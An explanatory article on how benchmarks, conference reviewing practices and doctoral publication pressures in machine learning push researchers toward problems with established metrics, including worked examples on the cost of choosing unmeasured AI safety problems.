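# Publication and Review Incentives in Machine Learning and the Pull Toward Benchmarked Problems

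## What is a benchmarked problem, and how is machine learning research judged?

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by people. Researchers compare their methods mostly by running them on shared tests called benchmarks, and reviewers can quickly understand the case for a paper that reports a better score than any earlier one. Critics have complained since at least the 1990s that this habit pulls research toward problems that already have a benchmark. Some people who work on AI safety also blame it for how few academics took up their problems before about 2021.

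### What a benchmark is

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into a learning problem, a dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. One of their examples is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s. The learning problem is to name the digit in a small grey image. The dataset has 60,000 training images from which the program learns and 10,000 test images on which researchers then grade it. The metric is the rule for turning the program's behaviour into a number. For MNIST it is accuracy, the share of test images that the program names correctly.

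A leaderboard ranks methods by their scores. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) reprints the MNIST leaderboard from February 1999, on which error rates ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network. The best result on a benchmark is called the state of the art, or SOTA. On MNIST, the best error rate has since fallen to about 0.13%, and researchers treat the problem as solved.

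Under the definition used in *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), data and a metric become a benchmark only when a community of researchers adopts them as its common way of comparing methods. A benchmarked problem is a research problem that has such a benchmark. An unmeasured problem has no accepted metric or test set.

### Reading a results table

Most papers put their scores in a table like this one, whose figures are invented. Bold type marks the best score in each column.

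| Method | Digits (10,000 test images) | Road signs (500 test images) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 92.0% | 88.4% |
| Earlier network | 98.6% | **91.2%** |
| New network | **99.2%** | 91.0% |

The authors of the new network would announce a new state of the art on digits, and a reader can probably grant it. A test score is an estimate. The measured error of a program f on n test examples is

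R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the program's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is 1 minus this error. What the reader wants to know is the error the program would make, on average, over an endless supply of new examples of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions under which the measured error is a fair stand-in: the test data played no part in building the program, the examples are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them.

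The number of test images needed depends on the gap between the methods. By the usual formula for sampling error, √(p(1−p)/n), chance moves a score near 99% on 10,000 images by about a tenth of a percentage point, so a lead of 0.6 points is very unlikely to be luck. On the road signs, the same formula gives about 1.3 points. The earlier network's lead there, shown in bold, is 0.2 points, or a single image, which is almost no evidence that it is the better method.

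Researchers routinely test a model, adjust it in light of the score and test again, so information about the test set influences the design, even though the test data are supposed to play no part in it. Hardt and Recht calculate how inaccurate the scores can become as a result. If someone fixes k models in advance and tests them on n examples, the largest gap between measured and true error grows roughly as √(log k / n). If each model depends on the scores of the ones before it, the gap can grow as √(k/n). Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 models and 10,000 test images give gaps of about 0.03 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, and a gap of 0.3 would make a leaderboard worthless. Comparisons of the public and final rankings in past competitions show little distortion of this kind, so the worst case seems to be rare.

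Even a sound score shows only that the new network is better on digits like these. Claiming that it is better at recognising images in general requires further evidence. ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition, has 1,000 categories, and Hardt and Recht count 118 dog breeds among them. The highest-scoring system is also not necessarily the most useful. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in its film recommendations. A team won in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms, but Netflix never put the full combination into service because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

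### From preprint to decision

A machine learning paper often appears first as a preprint, a version that its authors post online before peer review. They also submit it to a conference by a fixed deadline. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is among the largest conferences. It allows preprints but reviews papers double-blind, so authors and reviewers are not told each other's names, and it tells reviewers not to look for the preprint.

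Three or more volunteers usually review each paper, and many of them have papers of their own in the same round. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and to give an overall score from 1 to 6. The handbook's only example of a reason to reject a technically solid, borderline paper is "limited evaluation". Authors may answer each review in up to 10,000 characters. They can report new results in these answers but cannot revise the paper.

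An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and replies and settles the decision with a more senior chair. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the area chairs' judgment about how to combine reviews "largely determines our program". In the handbook, the organisers ask these chairs to treat unfashionable subjects fairly and remind them that new approaches cannot match the state of the art at first. They probably included the reminder because they had seen reviewers demand state-of-the-art results from new approaches.

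AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, recently took sixteen weeks to go from submission deadline to decision. Papers were due on 2 October 2025, reviews came out on 21 November, authors had nine days to reply, and decisions followed on 22 January 2026. Authors whose paper is rejected commonly revise it and submit it to the next conference, where they may face new reviewers. NeurIPS doesn't allow a paper to be under review at another archival venue at the same time, so a rejection can delay much of a year's work by months.

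In machine learning, the conference paper is the full and final version of most work, whereas in most sciences a conference talk is a preview of a journal article. People who hire machine learning researchers look for papers at a handful of leading conferences. The usual reason for preferring conferences is speed. A journal has no fixed date for its decision and may ask for several rounds of revision, while a conference promises a decision within months. The field moves fast enough for this to matter. For example, NeurIPS treated papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as simultaneous with its own submissions, and NeurIPS (2026) scheduled reviewing to begin on 29 May. Habit is another reason, since researchers send their best work to the places where others already look for it.

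### How shared tests became normal

In the 1950s and early 1960s, each laboratory reported success on its own data, and outsiders could not check the results. Woody Bledsoe and a colleague, for example, reported 78.4% accuracy for a method of reading hand-printed characters. Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs gathered 1,800 characters from 50 writers and ran the same method on them. Its accuracy was 19.6%, according to Orr and Kang.

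Bledsoe found the figure suspiciously low and asked for the data, which Highleyman mailed to him on punch cards. Bledsoe trained his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10, and got an error of about 60%. This may have been the first use of a separate test set. Chao Kong Chow, at another company, used the same split and reduced the error to 41.7%. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7%, and because all the groups had the same data, they could check each other's results.

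Fewer than twenty copies of Highleyman's data may have existed, and the practice did not spread far. It returned in the 1980s because DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, needed a way to tell whether its grants were producing progress. AI researchers had promised a great deal and delivered little, and John Pierce of Bell Labs had accused workers on machine translation of "glamor and deceit". In 1986 DARPA programme manager Charles Wayne restarted funding for speech recognition on new terms, under which a neutral government body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would prepare the data and the grading.

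This arrangement is called the common task framework. The statistician David Donoho says it consists of public training data, competitors who all have the same task, and a referee who automatically scores their programs on test data that the competitors cannot see. At first, officials doubted that measurement could rescue a hopeless technology, and researchers compared the evaluations to "being in first grade again". But sponsors could now see error rates fall from year to year, and some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA money.

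Academics also built shared tests. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began posting datasets online, partly to compare his own methods with a rival family of algorithms. His collection became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. It drew one of the earliest complaints about benchmark-driven research. Aha recalled for Hardt and Recht's history that Lorenza Saitta attacked the repository at a 1995 conference for letting researchers publish dull papers about small variations on existing algorithms.

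For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The oldest remembered a field in which everybody knew everybody and a demonstration succeeded if it made the audience gasp. The Penn Treebank, a body of text with each sentence's grammatical structure marked by hand, appeared in 1993, and groups started competing to raise their scores on it. These are a few people's recollections, but they fit the growth of the field, whose main archive had 715 authors in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022. Researchers who don't know each other can't rely on reputation to tell whose method works, and comparable scores gave them another way to judge.

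The interviewees disagreed about whether benchmarking had helped the field. Several said that shared numbers brought researchers together and got rid of elegant techniques that did not work. Others missed the field's earlier patience with odd ideas, and blamed the evaluations for the lack of support for neural networks until about 2011. Yet a benchmark brought neural networks back into favour. ImageNet's organisers ran a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017, and in 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton beat every other entry by a wide margin. A strong benchmark result can very quickly win sceptical researchers over to an unfashionable method, but only if someone has kept working on the method long enough for it to score well.

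### Problems without a test, and AI safety

Image classification suits this system very well. A person can look at a photograph and say whether it contains a dog, and about 49,000 online workers labelled images this way for ImageNet. Once the labels exist, anyone can use them to grade a method in minutes.

Supervising an AI system on work that the supervisor cannot check is hard to benchmark. For example, the system might write a very long program, and the person in charge might lack the skill or the time to tell whether it is safe to run. A metric for good supervision would have to count how often the supervisor approves bad work, which requires a grader who already knows which work is bad, and in the cases that matter most nobody does. Researchers can build a substitute, for instance by giving supervisors questions that are too hard for them but that an expert has already answered. They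 must then assume that success on these questions carries over to questions that no expert can answer, because the score cannot test this.

A researcher who improves an image classifier can test it on a task that reviewers already accept and compare the result with earlier scores. If the problem has no established measure, the researcher must also convince reviewers that it is real and that the experiment captures it before they will give weight to the results.

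The term "AI safety" has two senses, and any count of who worked on it depends on which one is used. The broad sense covers all research on making AI systems reliable and harmless, including robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). Parts of this research were easy to measure. For example, a researcher can blur a set of test photographs and record how far accuracy falls. The narrow sense covers keeping highly capable AI systems aligned with human intentions and preventing catastrophe. It includes the supervision problem, and ready-made metrics for this work were much harder to find.

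The safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside have argued for the incentive explanation of why few academics worked on safety problems without a metric before about 2021. According to this explanation, publication and review in machine learning rewarded better numbers on accepted benchmarks, so an academic who chose an unmeasured safety problem gave up the surest route to a published paper. On this account, some academics who would otherwise have worked on such problems stayed away from them.

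## Why do reviewers look for state-of-the-art results?

Reviewers often have only a few hours to decide whether a paper is valuable, which is hard to judge. The usual explanation for their interest in record scores is that they answer an easier question instead, whether the method beats the best score so far. A quick rule like this, used in place of a full assessment, is a reviewer heuristic.

In a post explaining their submission rules for 2027, the chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) say reviewers judge a paper's correctness and its significance. A paper is correct if convincing evidence supports its main claims. The chairs call this judgment "mostly objective", though checking the evidence can take a huge amount of work. A finding is significant if it is new, unexpected and important, which the chairs call an "entirely subjective" judgment. A record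 score on a familiar benchmark is attractive because it seems to measure significance objectively.

### Too many papers for the experienced reviewers

ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had 19,525 valid submissions in its latest round and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or about four per reviewer (ICLR, 2026). Reviewers had from 10 October to 1 November 2025 to write them, alongside their ordinary jobs or studies, according to the ICLR reviewer guide. The conference accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of submissions. Authors withdrew another 5,042 before any decision, and the acceptance rate among papers that received a decision was 39%.

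Submissions are growing much faster than the supply of reviewers. According to the fact sheet from ICLR (2026), submissions rose by 68% in a year and the pool of reviewers by 18%. (The fact sheet counts 21,674 reviewers for 2026, more than the retrospective does, so the second figure is approximate.)

ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), had the same trouble within a few months. Between its January and May 2026 rounds, submissions rose by 62%, to 17,087, while the number of qualified reviewers rose by 23%, to 10,636. The organisers lowered the qualifications for reviewing, assigned more reviews to authors with several papers, and admitted that review quality might suffer. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), 38% of the May papers came from authors with no available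 publication record. The organisers now accept only as many papers for review as their reviewers can handle. Papers submitted without a qualified reviewer go into a lottery for the remaining places.

Reviewers are unpaid, and many review because they have to. For the January round, every author had to register to review or have their own paper rejected unread.

Many reviewers are also inexperienced. A senior industry researcher told Gururaja and colleagues that reviewers are now mostly junior people who have not seen the effort that went into earlier papers. ACL Rolling Review points out in its guidelines that doctoral programmes don't often teach reviewing. The ICLR chairs worry that beginners may miss common mistakes in experimental design or misjudge how new a finding is. Some reviewers seem to use a language model to write their reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with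 AI Peer Review* (2025) reports a detection firm's estimate that AI wrote 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews in full, although such detectors make mistakes.

### How a score replaces a judgment

Suppose a reviewer has one evening for two papers. The first presents a better image classifier. Other researchers have already agreed that the task matters, that the test images represent it, that accuracy is the right measure, and which earlier methods count as competition. So the reviewer can find the bold number in the table, see whether the comparison looks fair, and form an opinion in an hour or two. The second paper proposes a way to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot check. Nobody has settled any of those points for this problem, so the reviewer must think them through before interpreting the paper's results.

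In *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, Rogers and Augenstein (2020) argue that conferences give reviewers an impossible task by asking them to rank very different kinds of papers and pick out roughly the top quarter, when papers near the cut-off hardly differ in merit. Rogers and Augenstein describe how SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, assigned up to nine extra reviewers to its disputed papers in 2006. The people discussing these papers were reportedly "nearly driven insane" by having to weigh, for example, one paper's incomplete evaluation against another's narrow usefulness.

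People who must decide under this much uncertainty fall back on heuristics. Rogers and Augenstein describe several that they regard as harmful, such as marking a paper down for its English, for a narrow topic, or for failing to beat the state of the art. They also borrow an idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that people often answer a hard question by unconsciously replacing it with an easier one. One replacement they suspect is "are there any obvious ways to improve this paper?" This would explain why EMNLP, a leading NLP conference, accepted 24.6% of long papers in 2020 but only 16.7% of short ones, which have less room for experiments. (The short papers may also have been weaker.)

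Reviewers often ask whether a paper beats the best existing result because that is easier than judging its contribution directly. They often treat a state-of-the-art claim as proof that a paper contributes something, and the lack of one as evidence that it doesn't. This shortcut saves the most time when the reviewer wants to reject the paper. According to The Gradient's *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, a reviewer who has found one reason for a low score can move on to the next item on the list. The shortcut works worst for a completely new idea, which has no predecessors and no leaderboard.

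Sensible advice to reviewers may also encourage them to look for state-of-the-art results. ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to make their criticisms specific, for instance by naming the recent methods a paper should have compared against instead of saying that comparisons are missing. This is fairer to authors, but it is easier to show specifically that a paper's method loses to method X on dataset Y than that its problem does not matter much. A reviewer who needs an objection that an area chair will accept will therefore probably choose the benchmark comparison.

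In a 2022 article, *Emerging Trends: SOTA-Chasing*, Kenneth Church and Valia Kordoni also blame the pursuit of record scores on weak reviewing and a lack of leadership in the field. Better reviewing might therefore not be enough to fix the problem if senior researchers don't put forward other goals.

### Evidence from interviews and reviews

Rogers and Augenstein argue from experience and did not count how often reviewers apply the heuristic. Gururaja and colleagues were more systematic, conducting 26 interviews of about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. About two-thirds of the interviewees were academics, split almost evenly between early, middle and late career. The interviewers report that for these researchers, better benchmark scores are the only results "self-justifying to reviewers". One interviewee said that the immediate goal of a typical paper "has to be to get another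 2%".

The phrase about self-justifying results is the interviewers' summary, and they don't say how many of the 26 interviewees would have agreed with it. They chose some participants because others recommended them, which can bring in people who think alike. The interviewees also spoke largely as authors, who have an obvious motive to blame reviewers. Some thought reviewing is inherently biased toward small steps, but far more accepted peer review in principle and worried about what rapid growth had done to it.

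Most of the interviewees had a low opinion of work that merely applies a known method to one more task. A mid-career researcher was happy to leave "pushing numbers" to graduate students. If this attitude is widespread, reviewers are rewarding papers they don't much admire, as one would expect if they use the score as a shortcut. The interviewees also thought that such papers become harder to publish over time, because after a new method appears, researchers show that it works on one task after another until the results no longer surprise anyone.

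Conference organisers, who can see far more reviews than any author, have noticed the heuristic too. The organisers of ACL 2021 wrote in their *Reviewing Advice* that some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that fell short of the state of the art, but they did not say how many.

Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, studied 684 reviews of 476 papers from ACL Rolling Review's 2022 rounds. GPT-4 searched the weaknesses section of each review and extracted a total of 1,776 passages that might show "lazy thinking", which means dismissing a paper on a superficial rule without real evidence. Two doctoral students with reviewing experience then sorted 500 of these passages into types, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements.

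The most common fault in reviews was asking for extra experiments without justifying the request, followed by complaints that the work was not novel enough and complaints about language errors. Reviewers also complained that papers failed to reach the state of the art, but this was not among the top three faults. The best direct evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that this is reviewers' most frequent objection to a paper.

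It may still understate how much reviewers rely on the heuristic. The passages come only from the lists of weaknesses, so they don't show when a record score won a reviewer over. Authors who expect the objection may hold a paper back until they have a record to report. ACL Rolling Review had also been warning reviewers against the heuristic since 2021, so some may have learned not to write it down. The labels are also rough. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two students scored 0.31 with the original guidelines and 0.52 after the team improved them and added examples.

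Reviewers' demands for extra experiments can also favour benchmarked problems. An author who works on image classification can download another dataset, run the method on it and give reviewers the result within days, while an author whose problem has no benchmark may have to design another test from scratch. Speed seems to matter. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), which analysed more than 28,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, found that papers were much more likely to be accepted when their authors replied to reviewers promptly and with substance. Benchmarked problems could therefore have an advantage even with reviewers who never ask about the state of the art.

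None of these studies isolates how much a state-of-the-art claim raises a paper's chances. The factors in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* are the paper's writing and structure, the circumstances of its submission, the exchange between authors and reviewers, and how much the reviewers disagreed. Even a strong correlation between record scores and acceptance would be hard to interpret, because methods that set records are often better and often come from groups that also write good papers. A cleaner test would randomly assign reviewers to versions of the same paper with different results tables.

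### Noisy decisions and the choice of a problem

Reviewers also often disagree about which papers to accept. In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 papers, about a tenth of all submissions, to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 26% of them. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. If both had chosen at random, the other would have rejected about three-quarters. An early estimate put the share of accepted papers that a second committee would reject at 57%, which Rogers and Augenstein mistakenly give as the share of all the papers on which the committees disagreed.

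The chairs of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and each again rejected about half of what the other accepted. Although the conference received more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, its decisions were not noticeably more arbitrary. This is evidence against the idea that more papers always mean worse decisions, although the experiment came before the surge of 2025 and 2026. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the NeurIPS chairs accept that they cannot make perfectly consistent decisions because everyone involved has limited resources.

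Noise in reviewing doesn't by itself favour benchmarked problems, and in one way it helps papers on other problems. If every reviewer insisted on a record score, a paper without one would never be accepted. When reviewers disagree about this, the paper may get sympathetic ones. Resubmitting also helps, though each attempt takes months. If the decisions are independent, a paper with a 25% chance at each conference has a 58% chance of getting into at least one of three.

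Noise in reviewing discourages authors from spending a long time on a single paper. Suppose that in one year an author can write either one ambitious paper with a 40% chance of acceptance or three modest papers with a 30% chance each. The ambitious paper yields 0.4 acceptances on average. The modest ones yield 0.9, and the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If reviewers could reliably tell which work was better, the ambitious paper would have a much higher chance and might be the better choice. As things stand, an author who needs publications has a reason to pick projects that finish quickly. Projects usually finish sooner when the problem already has data, a metric and earlier methods to compare with, because the author doesn't have to create them.

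Noisy review decisions also give researchers poor feedback. When reviewers reject a paper on an unusual problem, the author can't easily tell whether the idea was bad or the rejection was bad luck, whereas someone working on a benchmark at least knows whether the score went up.

### What organisers tell reviewers

The written rules discourage reviewers from requiring state-of-the-art results. In its 2026 guide, ICLR told reviewers not to reject a paper merely because it falls short of the best existing score. ACL Rolling Review lists this requirement among common problems with reviews and explains that such results are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a scientific contribution. If the authors don't claim a state-of-the-art result, reviewers should not treat its absence as a fault. Under the same guidance, reviewers should list extra experiments as suggestions, not as reasons to reject,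 unless the paper's claims depend on them.

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) goes further. Its *Acceptance Criteria* consist of two questions: does the evidence support the claims, and would some of the journal's readers be interested in the findings, provided the paper explains them clearly? Reviewers who are unsure whether readers would be interested should generally assume that they would. The editors deliberately avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and they tell reviewers not to reject work for failing to set a benchmark record. If the evidence falls short, authors can run more experiments or reduce their claims. These criteria suit an unmeasured problem much better, because authors don't have to show that they have improved on anything.

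Since 2026, NeurIPS has required authors to choose a contribution type, and reviewers interpret the usual criteria accordingly. The state of the art comes up in its guidelines only in the advice on theory papers, which don't have to outperform the best practical methods. For most other papers, reviewers consider several questions about significance, including whether the work handles a difficult task better than earlier work did.

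NeurIPS (2026) has a paper type called "Concept & Feasibility" for very new ideas that a single paper cannot fully test. It gives the example of the 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new design of neural network. That paper showed promising results on several tasks based on MNIST's handwritten digits, and did not try to explore everything the design could do. There is also a type for negative results. Both could suit a researcher working on a problem that no benchmark measures, but the organisers require high significance and originality for each. The researcher gets some freedom from benchmarks but is judged more strictly on the most subjective criteria, which are the ones that push reviewers toward shortcuts.

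It is unclear how much these rules have changed what reviewers do. EMNLP's organisers warned against most of the heuristics in 2020, and ACL Rolling Review adopted its list the following year. The heuristics still made up 24.3% of the review problems authors reported at ACL 2023, according to Purkayastha and colleagues. NeurIPS's organisers also concede in their 2026 handbook that unfashionable subjects often don't get fair treatment. This evidence suggests that the problem has persisted, but it doesn't compare reviews from before and after a rule change.

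Flagging specific sentences in a review may work better than giving reviewers general rules. Purkayastha and colleagues had two pairs of doctoral students rewrite the same 50 reviews. Both pairs had the official guidelines, and the second also had labels marking the lazy passages. Judges found the second pair's versions more constructive in 70% of comparisons and less constructive in 25%. ACL Rolling Review is now trying something similar with REVAS, a program that comments on a reviewer's draft. Since May 2026, it has checked for ten of the listed heuristics, including the demand for state-of-the-art results. Reviewers can choose whether to use it.

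### The case for the heuristic

A good score on a shared test still has some value as evidence, because other researchers can run the method on the same data and check the result. Bledsoe's method, for example, was highly accurate on his own hand-printed characters but not on somebody else's.

A score can also protect authors from favouritism. Rogers and Augenstein list the reputation of well-known laboratories among the heuristics that reviewers use. They cite a 1982 experiment in which the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology articles to journals under unknown names. The journals rejected many of them, citing flaws in their methods. Double-blind reviewing removes some of this bias, but reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper or may have seen the preprint. The best result on a public benchmark is hard to dismiss, even when it comes from a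 student at an obscure university.

Both advantages are smaller than they sound. Rogers and Augenstein point out that a reviewer with a few hours can't reproduce an experiment. The reviewer has to take the results table largely on trust. The authors may have tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals, or trained it on more data, and the record they beat may be out of date by the time they submit. Judging papers by their scores may also still favour famous laboratories, because the highest scores often require large amounts of data and computing power, and these laboratories have more of both.

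The defence justifies asking for a shared test when authors claim that their method performs better than others. ACL Rolling Review's rule allows for this, since it excuses only papers that don't claim a record. But the defence gives no reason to expect a record from a paper that explains why a method works or tries to establish what researchers should measure.

Reviewers have to use judgment for those papers, and banning one shortcut doesn't give them the time or expertise to do so. If they stop looking at scores, they might rely more on reputation or fashion. Rogers and Augenstein therefore want conferences to match reviewers to both the subject and the method of a paper, use different review forms for different kinds of work, and give each kind its own quota of acceptances, so that a paper on a new problem would no longer compete directly with one that improves the score on an old problem.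 NeurIPS has adopted part of this by interpreting its criteria differently for each type of paper, but it still uses the same review form for all of them.

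## Why does a benchmarked problem suit a doctoral student?

A doctoral student has about five years to learn a field, publish in it and find a job. Employers judge the student largely by accepted conference papers, and most students have only a few when they apply. If the student's problem already has a benchmark, the student usually has time to attempt more papers, and each one is more likely to be accepted.

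### How many papers employers expect

In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside estimated that students at top American departments took five to six years to finish, and that the median student led two papers at top machine learning conferences in that time. Those who became professors at top universities usually had at least eight papers when they graduated, and often about ten, though these counts may include papers that somebody else led. Hendrycks and Woodside didn't explain how they got these numbers, so the figures are best read as an informed guess. The two also say that the few prolific students are the most visible, which leads people to think that nearly everyone publishes a lot.

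Nobody seems to have repeated the estimate for 2025 or 2026, but expectations probably haven't fallen. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026) gives the opinion that in software engineering, a neighbouring field, a good academic interview requires "10 good papers" and that industry jobs now require as many. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) uses five years as the average length of a doctorate in North America and China, so ten papers would mean two a year.

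Very few people lead two papers a year. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) identified the computer scientists whose first-author output from 2018 to 2020 put them in the top 5%. Among those who published in both 2021 and 2025, the median was two first-author papers in each of those years, including preprints that no conference had accepted. An employer who wanted ten lead-author papers from a new graduate would be asking for five years of work at this small group's median rate. The group's average rose by about a third between those years because some members began to publish far more. Li and colleagues warn employers against holding everyone to that average.

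Publication lists have also grown because papers have more authors. If N researchers write P papers with k authors each, the average researcher can list P × k / N papers, so the list gets longer as k rises. In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) followed more than 200,000 early-career researchers in five science, engineering and health fields. Recent cohorts appear on more papers than earlier ones, but their output is flat or falling when Leibel divides the credit among co-authors.

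In computer science, too, the average active author appeared on more preprints each year, rising from 1.54 in 2010–2012 to 2.36 in 2023–2025, while the average number of authors per preprint rose from 2.64 to 4.75. When Li and colleagues divide each preprint equally among its authors, yearly output per person falls from 0.58 to 0.50 preprints over the same period. *Position* (2025), a paper on the strain on AI conferences, reports that AI faculty now each publish over 4.5 papers a year, twice as many as a decade ago. Professors are usually co-authors on their students' papers, so the increase probably reflects larger research groups as well as harder work.

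Co-authoring papers helps a student who needs a longer publication list, and benchmark work is probably easier to share because each co-author can run the method on a different dataset. Sharing doesn't help with the papers that a student must lead, which also have to be ready in time. A conference may take four months to reach a decision, so a project finished just before the student applies for jobs may come too late to count.

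### A worked example

Suppose a student spends the first year of a five-year doctorate on courses and then has 48 months for research. All the numbers in this example are invented. A project on a benchmarked problem takes 8 months and has a 30% chance of producing an accepted paper. A project on a problem without a benchmark takes 16 months and has a 20% chance. The student submits each paper once, and the outcomes are independent.

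| | Benchmarked problem | Unmeasured problem |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in 48 months | 6 | 3 |
| Chance of acceptance for each | 30% | 20% |
| Average number of papers | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of at least one paper | 88% | 49% |
| Chance of at least two papers | 58% | 10% |

The chance of at least one paper is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for each project and n is the number of projects. This gives 1 − 0.7⁶ for the benchmarked problem and 1 − 0.8³ for the unmeasured one. The difference is even larger for the chance of at least two papers, shown in the last row, and two papers would only match what Hendrycks and Woodside thought was the median for students at a top department.

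Projects on the unmeasured problem take longer because the student has to build the metric first. To study the supervision of AI systems, for example, the student must write suitable questions and recruit both the people who will supervise and the experts who know the answers. Hendrycks and Woodside note that evaluation by people is slow and expensive, and that universities often require an ethics board to approve it. The student must then make sure that the score rises when supervision improves and not for some other reason. The language researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed also said that work far from the field's current habits takes more time at the start.

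One reason for the lower chance of acceptance is that success is hard to show. On an accepted test, a higher score shows that the method works and by how much. On a new test, a high score may mean that the method is good or that the questions are too easy, and the student must do extra experiments to find out which. A low score is just as ambiguous, so the student may also spend months on an idea that somebody with a benchmark would have dropped.

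The other cause is that reviewers have nothing to compare the result with. If supervisors catch 70% of the system's mistakes, a reviewer can't tell whether that is impressive. The student can invent simple methods for comparison, but the reviewer may suspect the student made them weak on purpose.

In this example, the extra months the metric takes reduce the student's chance of publishing more than the sceptical reviewers do. If reviewers treated the two problems equally, the student would have three projects with a 30% chance each, and the chance of at least one paper would rise from 49% to 66%. If the metric already existed but reviewers stayed sceptical, the student would have six projects with a 20% chance each, and the chance of at least one paper would rise to 74%.

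The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. If the student can resubmit every rejected paper once without losing research time, the chance of publishing at least one paper rises to 99% on the benchmarked problem and 74% on the unmeasured one. The three projects on the unmeasured problem probably use the same metric, so their outcomes are unlikely to be independent. If reviewers don't trust the metric, they may reject all three papers. If they accept the first, the next two become quicker to write and easier to judge, and the student is the leading expert on a problem that is starting to have a benchmark.

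### If the paper founds a subfield

The table assigns every paper the same value, but a few papers get most of the attention. Hendrycks and Woodside found that, among papers published at a dozen leading conferences in 2016, the top 1% received about 53% of the citations and the bottom half less than 3%. A paper that introduces a new problem and a test that others adopt could be one of the highly cited few.

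Suppose a share q of the accepted papers on unmeasured problems start a subfield, and each of these is worth as much to a career as V ordinary papers. The student who chooses the unmeasured problem then expects credit equal to 0.6 × (1 − q + qV) ordinary papers, against 1.8 for the benchmarked problem. The two are equal when q(V − 1) = 2. If one accepted paper in ten starts a subfield, that paper would have to be worth 21 ordinary papers to make the choices equal.

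That isn't absurd for a paper that starts a subfield, but trying to write one is risky. Each project has a 2% chance of starting a subfield, so a student with three projects has about a 6% chance of doing it at least once. About half of the students who take this route would graduate without a paper. Even the successful ones might have to apply for jobs before anyone recognised what they had done.

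A funder who supported twenty such students would have much better odds, with a 70% chance that at least one of them founds a subfield. The field also gains more than the founder does, because everybody can use the new test. The unmeasured problem could therefore be a good investment for the field but a bad one for each student.

A student can also split the time between benchmarked and unmeasured problems. Four benchmarked projects and one unmeasured project fit into the same 48 months and give an 81% chance of at least one paper, only 7 points lower than six benchmarked projects. Some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees did something similar, taking on safe projects early in their careers as a hedge against riskier ones. On these numbers, the incentives give students a reason to limit their work on unmeasured problems, but not to avoid it completely. The student would still need an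 adviser who allowed the unmeasured project and a grant that paid for it.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

Economists have a general theory of this kind of choice. The main example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests did not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her rating.

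In their model, a worker divides attention between several tasks. Suppose there are two, and the employer can measure only one. Let t₁ be the attention to the measured task and t₂ the attention to the other. The employer sees x = t₁ + noise and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of b per unit of x. The worker's effort costs C(t₁ + t₂), so an hour is equally tiring on either task.

An extra hour on the measured task earns the worker a bonus of b, while an extra hour on the other task earns nothing, so any positive bonus draws all of the worker's attention to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like to do a certain amount of work anyway. A worker on a fixed wage has no reason to prefer either task and will divide that amount as the employer asks. When the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract has no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind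 risk.

However, if practice at one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task does less harm and may even help. For example, a student who learns to run experiments on ImageNet may later be better at designing a new test.

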